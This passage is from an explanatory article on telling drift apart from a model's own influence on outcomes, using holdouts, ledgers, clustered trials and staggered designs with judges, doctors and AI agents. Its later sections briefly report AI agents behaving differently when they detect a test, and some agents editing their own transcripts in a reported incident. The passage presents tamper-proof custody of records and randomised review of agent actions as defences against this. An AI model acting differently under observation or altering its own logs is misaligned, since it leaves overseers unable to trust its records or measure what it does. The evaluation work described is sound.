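The simple test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in much the same way. Suppose a "high risk" label leads doctors to treat half the patients, lowering their event rate from 30% to 20%, and to give up on the other half, raising their rate from 30% to 40%. The overall rate stays at 30%, so the test would miss the influence at any sample size. The test can therefore provide evidence of influence but can't rule it out. Testing each kind of patient separately would help if the evaluator knew which kinds to compare.

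Random predictions are unacceptable in many settings. A hospital, for example, can't tell doctors that a dying patient is safe. It can instead randomise whether doctors see the model's real prediction. This shows the effect of seeing this model's predictions, but not what would happen if another model gave the same patients different ones.

### Separating drift from influence

In courts, as in hospitals, a before-and-after comparison can't separate influence from drift. Liu and colleagues give the example of pretrial risk assessments. In 2017, New Jersey required judges to consider such an assessment and also nearly eliminated cash bail, so a later change in detention rates could come from either reform.

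Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change, but they can't tell whether the model caused the change, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains. The paper introduces a detector meant to pick out changes that predictions cause, and tests it on data that also contain drift from other causes. The three datasets contain artificially added influence, so the detector's performance in a live system is unknown.

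In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) sorts drift by which part of the data-generating process has changed and finds that different origins leave different patterns, which could help an evaluator locate a change. But "endogenous" in this taxonomy refers to mechanisms inside a causal model, and these can change for reasons unrelated to the deployed system. For example, a lender might learn that income now predicts repayment less well, but not whether its own lending caused the change.

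Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both sources of change into one formula. The data at time t come from the mixture

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)·D(θ) + αₜ·Pₜ,

where D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, Pₜ is a part that changes on its own, and αₜ is the weight of the second part. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary distribution map, and a weight of 1 gives pure drift.

The exogenous part can make retraining more stable. Suppose every unit added to a prediction lowers the average outcome by 1.5 units. Each round of retraining then overshoots by more than the last. If 40% of the data don't respond to the model, the overall response is only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and retraining converges toward a stable point, though that point moves whenever Pₜ does. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss from retraining, compared with always using the currently stable model, is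 bounded by a constant plus a term proportional to how far the stable point moves. Their proof assumes that the overall response is weak enough.

One experiment combined credit data on 30,000 people with simulated strategic responses. When the exogenous part moved at random, retraining did better if that part's weight shrank quickly, but when it stayed fixed, retraining did better if the weight remained large. So an evaluator can't infer from the size of the exogenous share alone whether retraining will keep up.

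The theory takes the weight as given, but it can't be determined from ordinary records. A default rate of 30% is consistent with an equal mix of 20% and 40%, or with three parts at 20% and one at 60%. One of the algorithms Lee and Zrnic analyse suggests a practical way to measure influence. It gives two slightly different models to two halves of the population in the same period. If the split is random, both halves face the same drift, and any difference beyond chance comes from the models.

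Results from a pilot may not carry over to everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on the error that depend on the response rate m/n, where n is the sample size and m is the number of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. In the worst case, people in the pilot make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. A navigation company could then see excellent results in a San Francisco pilot and poor ones across the Bay Area.

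They apply one of their limits to 60,147 German job seekers, of whom 1,816, or 3%, changed in at least one recorded feature within two weeks. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's average log loss on the original population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.30. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this, and the 3% who changed account for the other 0.29. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.69, so even a small response rate allows a large gap between the two losses.

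Rodemann and colleagues call this an illustration because applying the theory properly would require records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Some of the 1,816 people may have changed for unrelated reasons. Whatever the true number, the more people a job centre helps, the weaker the guarantee for a model trained on their records. The model fitted before anyone responded has the tightest guarantee, but later data still help to estimate how many people will respond.

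### Splitting an error rate into three parts

With the right comparison groups, an evaluator can estimate drift and influence separately. Suppose a lender's model had an error rate of 20% last year, before anyone used it. This year the lender runs the same unchanged model on three randomly chosen groups of applicants. In the first group, the lender records the predictions but nobody acts on them. In the second, the lender acts on the predictions, but applicants can't see or anticipate the rule. In the third, the lender acts on the predictions and applicants know the rule.

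| Group | Error | Increase over the previous row | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, before deployment | 20% | | |
| This year, untouched | 24% | 4 points | Exogenous drift |
| This year, system acts, rule hidden | 29% | 5 points | Performative effects |
| This year, full use | 33% | 4 points | Strategic response |

The Kenyan phone experiment came close to making the last comparison by hiding the model's weights from some participants, but a real lender would struggle to keep the rule from spreading between groups.

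The attribution depends on random assignment, no spillover between the groups, and additive effects. Random assignment can make only this year's groups comparable, so the drift figure also depends on last year's cases having come from the same kind of applicants and on the lender having measured errors the same way in both years.

A fourth group would test whether the two effects are additive. Suppose applicants in this group know the rule and adjust to it, but the lender ignores the predictions, and the error rate is 26%. Knowing the rule then adds 2 points to the error rate when the lender ignores the predictions and 4 when it acts on them. Acting on the predictions adds 5 points when the rule is hidden and 7 when it is known. Together they still add 9 points, but 2 of those arise only from the combination, and assigning them to either cause would be arbitrary.

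The groups also have to be large. With 1,000 people in each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points for the performative effect and from about 0 to 8 for strategic response. With 5,000 in each, the interval for strategic response narrows to roughly 2 to 6 points.

Hiding the rule from applicants removes only their strategic behaviour. If the lender has selected its model for making its own predictions come true, that steering is already present in the second group and would appear in the table as performative. Separating steering from performative effects would require another group, served by a version of the model not trained or selected on outcomes it influenced.

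### What each record can show on its own

Suppose the lender kept an intervention ledger but had no untouched group. It could use the recorded probabilities to compare one action or model version with another. But the model would have influenced every case in the ledger, so when the lender saw the error rise from 20% to 29% with the rule hidden, it couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to drift. If the ledger included cases where the system had a known chance of doing nothing, those cases would amount to a protected holdout.

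With a holdout but no ledger, the lender would know that full use adds 9 points to this year's error, but not which decisions added them. If it had used two versions equally often, one with an error rate of 25% and the other with 41%, it would see only the 33% average and couldn't identify the worse version. It also couldn't check that nobody had acted on predictions for the untouched cases.

A hidden test set collected last year would put the model's error at about 20% regardless of how people respond now, because its outcomes are already fixed. A test set refreshed with cases from full use would put the error at about 33% but wouldn't break that figure down. An evaluator still needs a hidden test set to guard against leakage. For example, a hospital that fits a new score to its unscored patients can't fairly test the score on those same patients, so it has to keep some of them out of training.

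### Spillover and shared markets

Influence can reach the untouched group indirectly. If rejected applicants tell their friends what the lender looks for, the error rate in the untouched group might be 26% instead of 24%. The decomposition would then attribute 6 points to drift and only 3 to performative effects.

The best available way to deal with spillover is to randomise whole hospitals, towns or regions. A two-level design also randomly varies the share of people exposed to the system in each region. If unexposed people have an error rate of 26% in regions where half the population is exposed and 24% in regions where nobody is, spillover accounts for the difference. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, cite a 2013 study by Crépon and colleagues that used this approach for job seekers, with labour markets as the clusters.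 They note that researchers have rarely applied it to people making decisions with algorithms.

Comparing whole regions requires a larger sample than comparing individuals because people in the same region resemble one another. Suppose 20 regions contain 1,000 people each, and the correlation between people in the same region is 0.02. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21. The 20,000 people then provide about as much information as 950 independent people.

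Regional trials fail when the regions share a market. If a training programme helps people compete for a fixed number of jobs, a small pilot will show a gain that disappears when everyone takes part. A two-level design can detect this in labour markets that are mostly separate, but not in the stock market, where a share has the same price in every region. The best option there is Schmitt's suggestion that a fund randomise some of its own orders, but this is still a proposal and would measure only that fund's effect.

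### When someone recognises the holdout

An agent that behaves differently under test may also behave differently when it can tell that a case belongs to the holdout. The evaluator can prevent this by having the system produce an output for every case before a separate program randomly decides whether to pass that output on. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes such a tool as "silently deployed" on cases where the decision-maker doesn't see its recommendation.

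*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies this randomisation within the runs of AI agents. In one benchmark, an agent handles orders for simulated customers. Each time it proposes an action of a kind chosen in advance, the test harness (the software that runs the test) records the proposal and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to have it reviewed or carry it out directly. Reviews raised the estimated success rate for several kinds of order handling. In a second benchmark, their effect varied between agents and tasks.

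The agent can't know the result of a future coin toss, but it may learn that reviews are common and become careful throughout. Sawarni and colleagues estimate the effect of one review both when later reviews remain random and when no more reviews follow. Neither estimate applies to an agent that has never expected a review.

People are harder to blind. A doctor will notice that a score is missing, but the person who later assesses the patient can be kept from knowing which patients had one. Applicants who believe they are being scored may adjust their finances even if they are in the untouched group.

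### Who keeps the ledger

A ledger is weak evidence if the system under test can edit it, as some agents edited their transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. The obvious remedy is outside custody, in which a separate program or organisation receives each entry as it occurs and the system cannot change it.

Sawarni and colleagues have tried part of this. In their experiments, the harness assigned and recorded the interventions, and their method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs. But the experiments were not designed to test whether an agent could alter the records. Outside investigators read OpenAI's transcripts after the July incident, but that is a weaker safeguard than holding a copy from the start.

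Custody also doesn't guarantee a complete ledger, because a harness records only what passes through it and agents may communicate by other routes. The analysis by Sawarni and colleagues assumes that one run doesn't affect another, which would be false if agents shared a message board.

When people make the final decision, they have to supply some of the entries. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends recording the algorithm's outputs along with descriptions of how advisors used them. Otherwise an evaluator may conclude that the model is bad when people ignored its outputs. Liu and colleagues mention an early trial in which caseworkers largely ignored the programmes that software suggested for job seekers.

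### Experiments that change the decision-maker

Even a properly randomised experiment can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Imai and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the others. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who sees a score only half the time may pay less attention to it than one who always sees it.

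Suppose a judge follows the score's recommendation in 30% of disagreements, plus 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of cases that come with a score, and that always following the score would raise the detention rate by 20 points. If every case has a score, the judge follows it in 70% of disagreements, and detentions rise by 14 points. If a trial provides scores in only half the cases, the judge follows them in 50% of disagreements, and the trial finds an effect of 10 points. The bias could also go the other way, because a judge who tires of frequent high-risk warnings would respond more to the score in such a trial than in full use.

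Raji and Liu simulated such reactions using data from the Wisconsin trial. Changing how the scores were distributed among simulated judges changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. A test in the original trial had found no sign that one case affected the next. Raji and Liu reply that this test reshuffled the order of cases without changing the share that had scores, so it couldn't detect a judge's response to that share.

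Randomising judges instead of cases removes this problem, but it doesn't show how the effect develops. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that assigns some decision-makers to always have the tool, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at random dates. Suppose the results for doctors in the sixth month are as follows:

| Doctors | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
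| Have just received it | 78% |
| Have had it since the first month | 74% |
| Have just lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points, but repeated use reduces the overall benefit to 4 points. Wang and Baiocchi call this decline habituation. Doctors who lose the tool do 4 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests they have lost some skill.

The same design helps separate drift from habituation. If the immediate effect was 10 points in the first month, the overall benefit has since fallen by 6. Changing conditions, such as a different mix of patients, account for 2 of those points by reducing the immediate effect, and habituation accounts for the other 4.

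A protected holdout in a hospital may therefore overstate the tool's benefit. If the hospital withholds the tool from a few patients whose doctors normally use it, the result may be close to the 66% figure for doctors who have just lost it. The hospital would then estimate the benefit at 8 points, twice the true figure. The holdout would show what happens if the hospital removes the tool now, not what would have happened if the hospital had never introduced it.

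Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changing behaviour at all. They compared their own design with the alternatives mathematically and in simulations, but they do not report a trial that used it. Staggered starts, one half of the design, have a longer record. Researchers in the online industry have used them to study how people's responses to advertisements change with exposure. The design also needs at least two decision-makers for every time period, and its estimates are noisier than those from randomising each decision. A small hospital may therefore have to choose between a precise but biased estimate and an unbiased one that is too uncertain to act on.
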